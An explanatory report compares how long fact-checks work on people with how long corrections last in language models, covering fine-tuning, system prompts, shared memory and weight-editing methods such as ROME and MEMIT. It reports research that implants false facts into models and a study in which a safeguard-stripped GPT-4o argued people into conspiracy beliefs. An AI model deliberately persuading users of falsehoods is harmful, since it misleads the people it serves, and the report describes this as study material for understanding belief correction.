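# Do corrections to a language model's false beliefs last? Testing them against later training, long contexts and contrary prompts

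## What it means for a correction to fade or be overridden

A large language model learns to predict text from very large amounts of it, and some of what it learns is false or out of date. Developers therefore correct models after their initial training, much as journalists and officials correct the public. Fact-checks usually make people's beliefs more accurate, but the political scientist Brendan Nyhan concluded in a research review, *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, that these gains often fade or are overridden by contrary messages from politicians and the media. Researchers can test whether the same happens to corrections in models, once they have defined what fading and being overridden would mean for a program.

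A correction is a deliberate change meant to make a person or model give a true answer where they previously gave a false one. Here, a model believes a statement if it consistently answers and acts as if the statement were true, whether or not it has inner experience.

During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. On 6 January 2020, police reported that 183 people faced legal action, including 24 whom police had charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Someone who believed the posts and then read the police update might change their answer from 183 to 24. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained a language model on the false posts, corrected versions of them or neutral text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The model asserted arson arrests in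 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after the neutral text. A developer who found such a model could train it further on the police figures until it answered 24.

### Decay and override

Suppose the person and the model both give the right figure at first but later go back to saying 183. The person may have heard nothing more about the fires and forgotten the right figure, or may have kept reading posts that repeated the wrong one. The developer may have trained the model further on customer-service dialogues that never mention a fire, or on data that included the old posts. A user may also have pasted one of those posts into the question.

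A correction fades, or decays, when it loses its effect even though nothing encountered since has contradicted it. It is overridden when it loses its effect because of a contrary cue, meaning a later message, document or prompt that supports the old falsehood or disputes the correction. Repeating a correction or protecting it from later changes may be enough to counter decay, but when contrary cues keep appearing, some control is needed over what the person or the model encounters.

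Fading and overriding are hard to separate in public life, because nobody can keep a population from hearing about a controversy, but an experimenter can control what text a model is trained on. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, changed single facts in a model and then trained it on ordinary web text. They had removed every passage containing a content word from the question or the true answer, so any loss of the change was due to fading. In one case they changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, and right afterward the model gave "Apple" a probability of 0.992. Less than half a pass through the new text lowered this to 0.297, and after two passes "Apple" was no longer among the three most likely answers. The most likely answer was now Intel, and the model did not return to Microsoft. By Nyhan's account,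 people whose corrections fade tend to return to what they believed before or to what suits their party, whereas a model can drift to a third answer that nobody taught it.

### Where a correction can sit

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each of its internal units affects the next. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the actual text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The weights stay fixed while people use the model.

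Developers first pretrain a language model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and gives the model a broad base of information. They then shape how it responds in post-training, by showing it example answers and rewarding it for good answers of its own.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. It is part of post-training, and a company may fine-tune a finished model again, for example to adapt it to legal work. Each round can disturb facts and corrections the model learned earlier.

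Context is all the text a model can use when it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. Developers measure its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A new conversation starts with a new context but the same weights.

A developer can put a correction into a model's weights by fine-tuning or by knowledge editing, a method that changes the model's answer about one fact. Every copy of the model then includes the correction, but any later round of training can damage it.

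The second place a correction can be made is the context. Anthropic's apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. Willison (2026) reported in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the earlier model's prompt stated that Donald Trump was the current president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose training data reached January 2026. A correction of this kind holds only where someone supplies the text. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompt do not apply to the programming interface through which other companies use the same models. In the prompt for a later model, Claude Opus 5, which Willison also quotes, Anthropic wrote that the model knows of certain recent events "only from this notice".

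Training partly determines how firmly a model holds to a statement in its context. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, wrote highly persuasive system prompts for false facts and found that the model often abandoned those facts when told to scrutinise its answers. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes strengthening the prompt's effect by training a model on many examples of facts supplied through a marked part of the prompt. On simple questions about facts absent from that training, the share of answers in line with the prompt rose from 0.09 to 0.65 with 100 training facts, and to 0.86 with 10,000.

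The third place is a store outside the model, such as a database, a search index or a file of notes, which the model consults when it answers. A correction's effect there depends on what else the store holds. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested models whose only source was a memory shared among several AI agents. When the memory held only a false entry, the models repeated it as fact in 97 to 99 percent of tests. Adding a true entry cut the share of answers giving only the false value to 15 percent, but that share rose to 42 percent when the memory held three or more false entries and one true one.

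### What counts as time

A correction to a model's weights does not fade with time alone, as a person's memory does. If the weights stay fixed, the model will assign the same probabilities to the possible answers ten years later, given the same question in the same context. Its facts may be out of date by then because the world has changed, but that is different from the correction fading.

A model's "time" therefore has to be counted in later training steps (each of which adjusts the weights once), later corrections, or tokens of context. A correction can decay or be overridden over any of these measures of time, as the bushfire figure illustrates.

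| What passes | Decay | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks, for a person | Hears no more about the fires and forgets the figure | Keeps reading posts that say 183 |
| Training steps | Fine-tuning on film reviews | New training data contain the posts |
| Later corrections | A thousand edits on other subjects | A later edit puts 183 back |
| Tokens of context | A long conversation about gardening | A user insists on 183 |

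Nobody can say how many weeks of a voter's life correspond to training a model on 60,000 web documents, so a claim that models lose corrections "faster" than people has no clear meaning. Researchers can compare how much of a correction remains after a stated amount of exposure, and which kinds of exposure weaken it.

### Measuring what is left

Retention is the share of a correction's initial effect that is left at a later test. Let *C* be the percentage of right answers in a corrected group and *U* the percentage in an uncorrected group, with 0 marking the first test and *t* the later one:

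$$R_t = \frac{C_t - U_t}{C_0 - U_0}$$

The groups can be people or copies of a model. Suppose that at the first test the corrected group answers 80 percent of the questions correctly and the uncorrected group 20 percent, an effect of 60 points. At the later test the figures are 55 and 25 percent, an effect of 30 points. Retention is 30/60, or one half. Using only the corrected group's scores would overstate retention as 55/80, or more than two thirds.

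For a model, the uncorrected group is a copy that gets the same later training but not the correction. This comparison is needed because training by itself changes a model's answers. Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of a model on false statements about capital cities and a matched copy on true ones. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the copy trained on false statements scored 4.39 points below the original model but only 0.31 points below the copy trained on true ones. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the additional training rather than the falsehoods.

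The effect of a correction also needs to be measured against the model's accuracy before editing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, point out that common tests of editing methods do not check whether the model was wrong beforehand. On one such test, a model answered 47 percent of the questions correctly before editing and 97 percent after, so editing raised its accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

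Published figures do not always use this formula. Wen and Zhang's "retention rate" is the share of questions on which the model still gives the edited answer. In their set-up the two measures are nearly equal, because every edit worked at first and an unedited model would rarely name Apple as the maker of Windows Mobile. Averages can also hide changes in individual corrections. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that unrelated fine-tuning removed many edits but also made some succeed that had failed before. If ten corrections stop working and ten others start, retention is still 1. When the initial effect is small, a change in a few answers can greatly alter the ratio.

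### Three failures that look alike

A corrected model can fail the later test, by answering 183, for three reasons. The correction may be gone from the weights. It may still be in the weights but no longer affect the model's answers. Or the model may still answer a plain question correctly, but something in the test prompt outweighs the correction.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show that telling the first two apart depends heavily on when the model is tested. They trained a small model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on biographies of new people, with answers in the same range as set B's. Recall of set A collapsed, partly recovered even though the model never saw those people again, and then slowly declined. Anyone who tested the model only at the low point would have concluded that the facts were lost.

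They traced the collapse in a simplified network, in which each fact enters as a key,

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where μ is common to all facts, *e* is specific to one of them, and α sets how much they share. Early in the new training, the internal state of every old fact moves at a rate of about −α times the average error on the new facts. All the old facts thus shift together. The output tilts towards the new kind of answer, while the differences that tell one old fact from another survive. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, normalization, a standard step that rescales each internal state to a fixed length, causes training to reverse the shift. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep piling up meanwhile, and these do the lasting damage. In a pretrained language model, Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing a single direction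 from each weight update.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) defines knowledge as retained if some modification to the model restores its old performance, and calls the forgetting "spurious" in that case. The modification must not reteach the facts, so any examples used for it have to leave them out. There is also evidence that models nobody has corrected can hold knowledge their answers don't reflect. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes (simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input) perfectly separated true from false negated statements in two pretrained models. One model's answers reflected the distinction only weakly and the other's tended to reverse it, but post-training repaired the answers.

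When a prompt overrides a fact the model still stores, the weights may not need repair. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested models on 300 false premises, each presented once alone and once inside a routine task. Models that corrected a premise when it stood alone failed to correct it in the task. Similarly, a model might answer 24 when asked how many people police charged, but still write a press release about 183 arsonists on request. The easiest way to check whether the prompt is responsible is to ask the bare question again in a fresh context. If the model still doesn't give the right answer, the correction may be hidden or erased. A failed attempt to recover it does not prove that it was erased, because another method might have worked.

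### False facts as stand-ins

Most experiments on models implant invented or false statements, such as that Apple created Windows Mobile, and treat these as stand-ins for corrections of real errors. This makes the cause clear, because an answer that appears nowhere else must come from the implant. But a false implant contradicts whatever the model learned about the subject in pretraining, which may support a true correction.

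Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts of varying plausibility by training a model on thousands of generated documents that treated each one as true. The least plausible facts took more documents to implant and were more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

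Language models may learn true statements more easily than false ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on data in which right and wrong answers were equally frequent. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights preferred the right answer 59 percent of the time, while models with 26 million or fewer did no better than chance. The proposed explanation is that random errors are harder to learn because they follow no rule, which implies that a coherent set of falsehoods would not be harder to learn for that reason.

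A true correction may outlast an implanted falsehood, but not always. Huang and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's chief scientist, a post that passed from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki. A model's pretraining data may contain a great deal of text from before the change, which supports the outdated answer. Popular myths are hard to correct for the same reason. Among the false facts that researchers implant as stand-ins for true corrections, the plausible ones probably come closest to the real thing. Slocum and colleagues trained classifiers to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements by the model's internal activity, and the classifiers caught most of the implants but missed the most plausible ones. Experiments with plausible false facts are a better guide to how long a true correction will last than experiments with an altered law of gravity.

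## How long fact-checks work on people, and what undoes them

Experiments with people support the view that corrections usually work but often don't last, though the results differ on how much of a correction is left after a week or two. Nyhan came to this view and argued against an earlier idea he had helped to start, that corrections backfire and make people believe the falsehood more. For years, that idea was the best-known explanation of why political falsehoods survive fact-checking.

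### The backfire dispute

In 2005 and 2006, Nyhan and the political scientist Jason Reifler ran five experiments with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Each student read a realistic mock news article in which a politician made a doubtful claim about a subject such as the Iraq war or stem cell research. Some versions included a passage debunking the claim. In two of the five experiments, the correction increased belief in the claim among students already inclined to accept it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a "backfire effect" when they published the results in 2010.

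Nyhan and Reifler concluded only that corrections may fail and can sometimes backfire, strengthening a false belief among the people most likely to hold it. Many readers took their paper to show that all corrections do harm, or that backfiring is the main reason false beliefs last. Other researchers looked for the backfire effect in a much larger series of experiments and found no sign of it. Nyhan and Reifler then joined them for a study in which correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime made beliefs more accurate among supporters of both presidential candidates. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also found that corrections help, although they help less on real political questions.

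Psychologists also had reason to expect corrections to backfire, because a correction usually has to repeat the false claim, and people tend to judge familiar statements to be true. Someone who first hears a falsehood from a fact-check might later remember the claim and forget the verdict. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) tested this with claims that few people had heard before. It measured how far participants' reasoning agreed with the false claims, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the first experiment, people who had seen only the corrections a week earlier scored 5.40, and those who had seen nothing scored 5.06. This small backfire did not appear in a larger second experiment, where the scores were 4.99 and 5.01, or in a third.

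Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, used invented news reports. One said that a footballer's absence from a match was not due to a failed drug test, although nothing earlier in the report had suggested a failed test. Such corrections did not backfire, either immediately or after a week. When the researchers chose stories to make readers doubt the correction, the evidence was mixed. Backfiring may therefore happen when people distrust a correction, but it is too rare to explain why so many false beliefs last for years.

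### Why false beliefs survive corrections that work

Some of these beliefs have lasted a long time. In a 2015 poll that Nyhan cites, 42 percent of Americans believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, although the US government had concluded that Iraq had no significant stock of them. In another poll that year, 29 percent said that Barack Obama, a Christian, was a Muslim. Some respondents may have been expressing dislike rather than belief. When researchers tested this by paying people for correct answers, false answers on the most prominent disputes fell only modestly. Nyhan concludes that most of these answers are sincere.

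One reason is that corrections rarely reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 US election, fewer than half of the Americans who visited an untrustworthy news site also visited a major fact-checking site. Of those who read an article that fact-checkers had examined, only 3 percent read the fact-check. An experiment that shows every participant a correction can therefore measure how fact-checks affect their readers, but it provides little evidence of their effect on the public.

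The effects of fact-checks also fade. Most people see a given fact-check once at most, but they may hear a politician they trust repeat the false claim for years. A lack of information doesn't fully explain disagreement about climate change, because in the United States the people who know the most about science are the most divided along party lines. Nyhan's explanation is that knowledgeable people follow politics more closely and so pick up more cues from their own side.

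Nyhan's main example is the false claim that Obama was born outside the United States. In April 2011 Obama released his long-form birth certificate from Hawaii. Belief that he was born in the United States rose immediately, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level. Trump, who had promoted the claim, disavowed it in the autumn of 2016, which seems to have reduced false belief again.

We can't tell from the polls how much of the 2011 gain faded and how much was overridden. The later change is more informative because Trump, whom many believers trusted, changed his position without adding any evidence about where Obama was born. Still, this is a single case with no comparison group, and other events in an election year could have affected the answers.

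Nyhan therefore advises fact-checkers to try to influence politicians as well as the public. In one field experiment, researchers reminded state legislators that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Those legislators were less likely to make claims that fact-checkers examined or that others publicly questioned. Discouraging such claims prevents contrary cues, so fact-checkers don't have to correct their effects later.

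### How much is left after a week or more

Ecker and colleagues' second experiment gives enough detail to work out retention. American participants recruited online read a set of short claims, half of them false. Some then saw each false claim again with a red cross and the word "FALSE". Participants rated their belief from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), either after a one-minute puzzle or a week later. Each participant took only one of the two tests, so an earlier rating could not influence a later one.

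| Average belief in the false claims | At once | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claims only | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| Read the claims, then the corrections | 1.92 | 3.82 |
| Difference made by the corrections | 1.96 | 1.24 |

The two differences give the retention:

$$R = \frac{5.06 - 3.82}{3.88 - 1.92} = \frac{1.24}{1.96} \approx 0.63$$

About 63 percent of the effect was left after a week. Because the groups were small, the published standard errors are compatible with anything from about 40 to nearly 90 percent.

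After a week, average belief in the false claims had nearly doubled in the corrected group, from 1.92 to 3.82, but it had also risen among people who read the claims without any correction. The claims probably seemed more believable because they had become familiar. The corrections still lowered belief relative to this higher baseline, which the corrected group's scores alone would not show.

The choice of comparison group matters just as much. People who had never seen the claims gave them an average rating of 4.29. Compared with that baseline, the corrections lowered belief by 2.37 points at first but by only 0.47 a week later, about 20 percent of the original effect. A week after the correction, people believed the claims clearly less than if they had seen them uncorrected, but only slightly less than if they had never seen them.

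The way researchers ask also affects the result. Ecker and colleagues gave participants statements that someone who believed the claims would tend to agree with, but that did not repeat the claims. On this indirect measure, the difference between the corrected and uncorrected groups shrank from 1.73 to 0.53 points, leaving only about 31 percent. The direct question repeated the claim, which may have helped people remember that they had seen it marked false.

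Several studies during the COVID-19 pandemic followed people for a week or more after a correction. Vraga and Bode (2021), in *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively*, showed Americans a simulated Facebook feed. Some feeds included a World Health Organization graphic explaining that a hot bath does not raise body temperature or prevent infection. Either the organization or an ordinary user posted the graphic, on its own or in reply to a false post. All four versions reduced the belief that hot baths raise body temperature, and three still had a detectable effect about a week later. None immediately changed the belief that baths prevent infection, which most participants already rejected.

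Porter, Velez and Wood (2023), in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, tested real fact-checks on 10,600 people. One of the false claims was that mRNA vaccines alter a person's DNA. Reading a correction made participants' ratings of the claims more accurate by an average of 0.16 points on a four-point scale. Porter and colleagues questioned participants in seven of the countries again two weeks later. By then, 39 percent of the initial gain remained, but this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), so they could not rule out that the effect had disappeared.

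Nyhan and colleagues ran similar experiments in the United States, Great Britain and Canada. Participants read either four unrelated articles or four fact-checks of claims such as that antibiotics cure COVID-19 or that the virus is a Chinese bioweapon. The fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims by about 30 percent in the United States and 45 percent in Great Britain. Dartmouth's *Fact Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions Need Boosters* reports that the fact-checks worked best on the people most open to such claims, but that the effects did not last in the two countries where the team ran follow-up surveys.

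These experiments all had an uncorrected group, so their results can be compared. The figures for Vraga and Bode are averages across the four versions of the graphic, and those for the American and British surveys are upper limits.

| Experiment | Time since correction | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Ecker and colleagues: obscure claims | One week | 63% |
| Vraga and Bode: hot baths and body temperature | About a week | 65% |
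| Porter and colleagues: vaccine claims, seven countries | Two weeks | 39%, possibly none |
| COVID-19 fact-checks, Great Britain | Weeks | At most about a third |
| COVID-19 fact-checks, United States | Weeks | At most about a quarter |

Fact-checks seem to have kept less of their effect when the subject was more prominent and more political. Ecker and colleagues had picked claims that almost nobody knew, and bathwater is not a contentious subject. But rumours about vaccines and bioweapons kept circulating between the first survey and the second. Some of the loss in those studies may therefore be due to overriding, even though the researchers showed participants nothing that contradicted the fact-checks. The studies also differed in their delays, participants and scales, so the pattern is only suggestive.

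Other results are more encouraging. Porter and Wood reported in 2021 that fact-checks in four countries still had effects after two weeks. In *COVID-19 myth-busting*, Challenger, Sumner and Bott (2022) showed British participants corrections of 11 myths, including the claim that face masks do not reduce transmission. Belief in the myths was still below its starting level when they tested 1,291 people again after 6 to 20 days. But everyone in the study saw corrections, in one of three formats, so it cannot show how much of the drop in belief came from the corrections and how much from news coverage or from answering the same questions three times.

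The most durable effect came from a different kind of correction, a conversation with a language model. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model replied to the particular reasons each person gave. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still about that much lower two months later. The effect may have lasted because a conversation takes more effort than reading a fact-check, or because it deals with the person's own evidence. Either explanation suggests that how much a correction fades depends on how it is made as well as on how much time has passed.

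### Forgetting the correction

One explanation for why the effect of a correction fades is that people remember the false claim but forget the correction. Psychologists distinguish familiarity, a quick sense of having met something before, from recollection, the slower recall of details such as where a claim appeared and whether it was marked false. Recollection weakens considerably over a week, while familiarity changes little. Someone who reads a corrected claim again may therefore recognise it without recalling that it was marked false, and take its familiarity as a sign that it is true.

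If this is right, confirmations of true statements should last better than corrections of false ones, because familiarity and recollection then lead to the same answer. Ecker and colleagues found signs of this. Average belief in the confirmed true claims fell only from 6.00 to 5.70 over the week, while belief in the corrected false claims doubled.

Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, tested the role of memory more directly. Participants rated the accuracy of headlines from 1 to 4, saw corrections, and then rated the same headlines again. One false headline named Virginia, instead of California, as the state that receives the most federal money. Participants also said how sure they were that they had seen a correction of each headline. Wahlheim and colleagues repeated the test after a week with 351 people and after a month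 with a separate group of 369.

When people confidently recognised a correction at both tests, their belief in the headline stayed well below its starting level. When they recognised it at first but not later, their belief rose again. It had returned part or all of the way to its starting level after a week, depending on the type of correction, and about all of the way after a month. When people recognised the correction at neither test, it had usually done little to lower their belief, and in some cases they believed the headline more than before.

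That last result resembles the backfire effect, but it applies only to corrections people did not remember. Averaged over all headlines, every type of correction still reduced belief after a month. An earlier month-long study by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, which Wahlheim and colleagues summarise, found that belief returned towards its original level to the extent that people had forgotten the corrections, but on average never rose above it.

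These patterns do not prove that forgetting brings the belief back. The researchers did not control which corrections people forgot, and belief could instead affect memory, since someone who has come to accept a headline may assume that nobody corrected it. The comparison between types of correction is better evidence, because Wahlheim and colleagues assigned the types at random. Some corrections repeated the false detail and labelled it false, some gave only the true detail, and some gave both. Giving both at least doubled the odds that people confidently recognised the correction, compared with giving the true detail alone. It also kept belief lowest after a week and after a month. However, people spent 16 seconds looking at the two details and 8 seconds looking at a single one, so the extra time may have contributed.

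The memory account has limits. Wahlheim and colleagues found that belief in confirmed true headlines also slipped back, more after a month than after a week. They also avoided strongly political headlines. On political subjects, a person can remember a correction and still distrust whoever made it. A reminder would help someone who had forgotten that Obama published his birth certificate, but probably not someone who thought it was forged.

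### When a contrary message follows

Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022), in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, designed an experiment that could distinguish whether the effects of accurate reporting fade with time or are overridden by later reading. They surveyed Americans in four rounds, the last with 2,898 participants, and randomly varied what people read about climate change. According to MPR News' *Factual climate change reporting can influence Americans positively, but not for long* (2022), participants first read an accurate science article. In later rounds they read another science article, an opinion article sceptical of climate science, an article about the political dispute, or an unrelated article.

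Global Plant Council's *Science coverage of climate change can change minds briefly* reports that immediately after reading a science article, people held more accurate beliefs about climate change and were more likely to want the government to act on it. These effects had largely disappeared by later rounds of the study. Sceptical opinion articles also reversed the gains in accuracy, while articles about the political dispute had no measurable effect.

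The unrelated article makes it possible to distinguish fading from the effect of a contrary message. Suppose two randomly assigned groups read the same science article, and later one group reads about an unrelated subject while the other reads a sceptical opinion piece. If the first group's beliefs slip back, the correction has faded. If the second group's beliefs slip back further, the difference is due to the sceptical piece, because random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike.

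The experiment does not perfectly separate fading from overriding. Participants who read an unrelated article for the study may have seen sceptical material about climate change elsewhere, and any effect of that material would be counted as fading. The estimate of overriding is more secure, because all participants could see outside material but only some read the study's sceptical articles.

According to GW Today's *Study*, Republicans and people who rejected climate science became more accurate after reading the science coverage, which again counts against a general backfire effect. But Republicans were more likely than Democrats to express disbelief in the scientific consensus after reading sceptical opinion articles. So the same people could accept a correction and then abandon it after reading an argument that suited their side.

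Articles about the political dispute had no effect in this experiment, although reading an argument against the science undid the correction. The lack of effect is harder to reconcile with Nyhan's earlier review, which warned that party cues in news coverage encourage people to side with their party. One or two articles may be too few to change people's views of where each party stands, especially on an issue as familiar as climate change.

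A contrary message may work without an argument, because repeated exposure alone can make people more receptive to a falsehood, even one that conflicts with what they believe. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* describes two experiments in which about nine in ten participants accepted that humans are changing the climate. Participants still found sceptical claims truer the second time they encountered them.

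A correction can sometimes counter a misleading message if the two appear together. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, news coverage that gave undue weight to contrarian scientists lowered people's estimates of how far climate scientists agree. This effect was cancelled when the coverage was presented with either a statement of the actual level of agreement or an "inoculation" message explaining the misleading technique behind such coverage. People who see a correction alongside the misleading material don't have to remember the correction.

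Language models can now produce contrary messages tailored to each reader. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The difference in size between these two changes was not statistically reliable.

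The model then had a second conversation with the people it had misled and corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. Costello and colleagues measured these changes immediately, so the results show that a correction can reverse a persuasive falsehood but not that the reversal lasts. In a later experiment, they told the model to use only accurate information. Its arguments for conspiracy theories then raised belief by only about 4.6 points, while its arguments against them remained roughly as effective as before. Restricting the source of the false claims helped, which is consistent with Nyhan's advice about politicians.

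### Whether repeating a correction helps

If people forget corrections, repeating them may help. The American and British COVID-19 experiments tested this by randomly assigning fact-checks in two successive rounds, so that some participants read them in both rounds, some in only one and some in neither. If repetition made corrections last longer, people who read the fact-checks twice should have ended up with more accurate beliefs than those who read them only in the second round.

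The fact-checks reduced false beliefs each time people read them, but an earlier reading neither strengthened nor weakened the effect of a later one. When the researchers questioned the American participants again seven months later, they found no consistent effect from either round. Repeating a fact-check restored its effect for a while but did not make it last longer. Two readings may be too few to make the effect last, and the study cannot show what would happen if people saw a correction every week for a year.

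Laboratory studies of repeated corrections have also given mixed results. Ecker and colleagues cite earlier work in which several retractions reduced people's reliance on a falsehood more than one did. They also cite an experiment in which older adults, after three days, were more likely to misremember a myth as a fact if they had seen it retracted repeatedly. Wahlheim and colleagues' findings suggest that corrections stating both the false and the true detail are better candidates for repetition than those stating only one.

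Repeated fact-checking may also make people doubt true claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these measures reduced belief in both false and true claims. The effects in Hong Kong were in similar directions but were not statistically significant. Anyone who repeats a correction should therefore also check belief in true statements, because people who have only become more doubtful in general will reject the falsehood too.

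## Putting a correction into a model and checking that it took

A correction has to work before a developer can test whether it lasts. A right answer to the obvious question is weak evidence that it worked, because a model can learn to answer that one question correctly while still using the falsehood everywhere else. Some correction methods fail in this way much more often than others.

### Stating the fact in the prompt

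The simplest method is to put the fact in the context, as Anthropic did when it told Claude who was president. For the bushfires, a developer could add a sentence to the system prompt saying that police charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose. In each layer of a language model, an operation called attention lets every token draw information from the tokens before it, so the model can use the added sentence when it reaches a question about arson. The correction takes effect immediately and takes almost no extra compute.

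In-context editing also gives the model worked examples, some showing how to apply the new fact and others showing when to ignore it. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) tested it on Meta's 2023 model LLaMA2-7B with 120 edits, each replacing a fact with an invented alternative. The model gave the new answer to every direct question and to 89 percent of paraphrases, but it kept its original answers to only 34 percent of questions about unrelated facts. When a prompt cast doubt on the new answer, the model almost always dropped it.

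Newer models make better use of their prompts, but the old belief is still in the weights, and a challenge can bring it back.

### Editing the weights directly

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers developed several ways to change one fact in a model's weights without retraining it. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng, David Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov introduced in 2022. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network with two weight matrices. ROME treats the second matrix, *W*, as a memory that turns keys into values. A key, *k*, is the list of numbers the layer computes when it reads the end of a subject's name, such as "Windows Mobile 6.5". The value, *Wk*, adds information about that subject to the model's internal state.

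To change the developer of Windows Mobile from Microsoft to Apple, ROME first computes the subject's key, *k*\*, by averaging over several texts that mention it. It then searches for a value, *v*\*, that makes the model answer "Apple". Finally, it changes the matrix so that *k*\* produces *v*\*:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

The columns of *K* are keys collected from ordinary text, so *C* records which directions keys usually point in. Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves exactly *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which is small when the two keys' subjects have little in common. Mathematicians call this change to the matrix "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row of numbers.

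ROME edits a layer chosen by causal tracing, which involves scrambling the subject's name inside the model, restoring one internal state at a time, and noting which states bring the right answer back. Later work found that where a fact seems to be stored is a poor guide to where an edit will succeed. Cao and colleagues therefore studied models after editing. They found that attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and the feed-forward networks together suppressed the old one.

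MEMIT, from the same group as ROME, changes many facts at once and spreads the work over several layers. For each fact *i*, it finds the internal state *z* that would produce the new answer at the last of the chosen layers, *L*. It then works through the layers in order. At layer *ℓ* it tries to close this part of the remaining gap between *z* and the current state *h*:

$$r_i^{\ell} = \frac{z_i - h_i^{L}}{L - \ell + 1}$$

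Cao and colleagues applied MEMIT to layers 4 to 8 of LLaMA2-7B. The edit to the first of these layers closes a fifth of the gap, the next closes a quarter of what remains, and the last closes whatever is left, so no single matrix has to change very much.

AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to protect the model's other knowledge more strictly. It collects keys from text about facts the model should keep, $K_0$, and finds the directions that these keys hardly use. These directions form what mathematicians call a null space. A projection matrix *P* restricts the edit Δ to them, so that $PK_0$ is close to zero:

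$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta PK_0 \approx WK_0$$

The outputs for the protected keys therefore stay nearly the same whatever the edit does. But the protection is only as good as the sample of text. Slocum and colleagues used 20,000 Wikipedia passages.

MEND, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022, trains a second network to produce the edits. Ordinary training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight. For one token and one matrix, the gradient is the product of two lists of numbers: the layer's input *u* and an error signal δ. MEND's editor network turns these into a new pair and applies

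$$W' = W - \alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\,\tilde{u}^{\top}$$

where α sets the size of the step. The developer trains the editor in advance on many sample edits. Its training favours updates that also change the answers to paraphrases and penalises those that disturb unrelated answers. After that, each edit is very quick, but a new model needs a new editor.

Direct edits need little data and computation, and they work well on simple tests. These are Cao and colleagues' results for LLaMA2-7B, with in-context editing for comparison.

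| Share of answers | In-context editing | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer to the direct question | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New answer to a paraphrase | 89% | 81% | 83% |
| Unrelated answers preserved | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| New answer kept under doubt, first measure | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| New answer kept under doubt, second measure | 5% | 41% | 54% |

The edits did much worse on questions about the consequences of a new fact. Cao and colleagues made another 120 edits and asked questions that combined each new fact with other facts. On the easier of two measures, ROME reached 20 percent and MEMIT 18 percent. On the harder one, neither got above 4 percent. ROME preserved only 53 percent of the model's other answers about the edited subject, and MEMIT 41 percent. These edits link a name to an answer but don't teach the model what else would follow.

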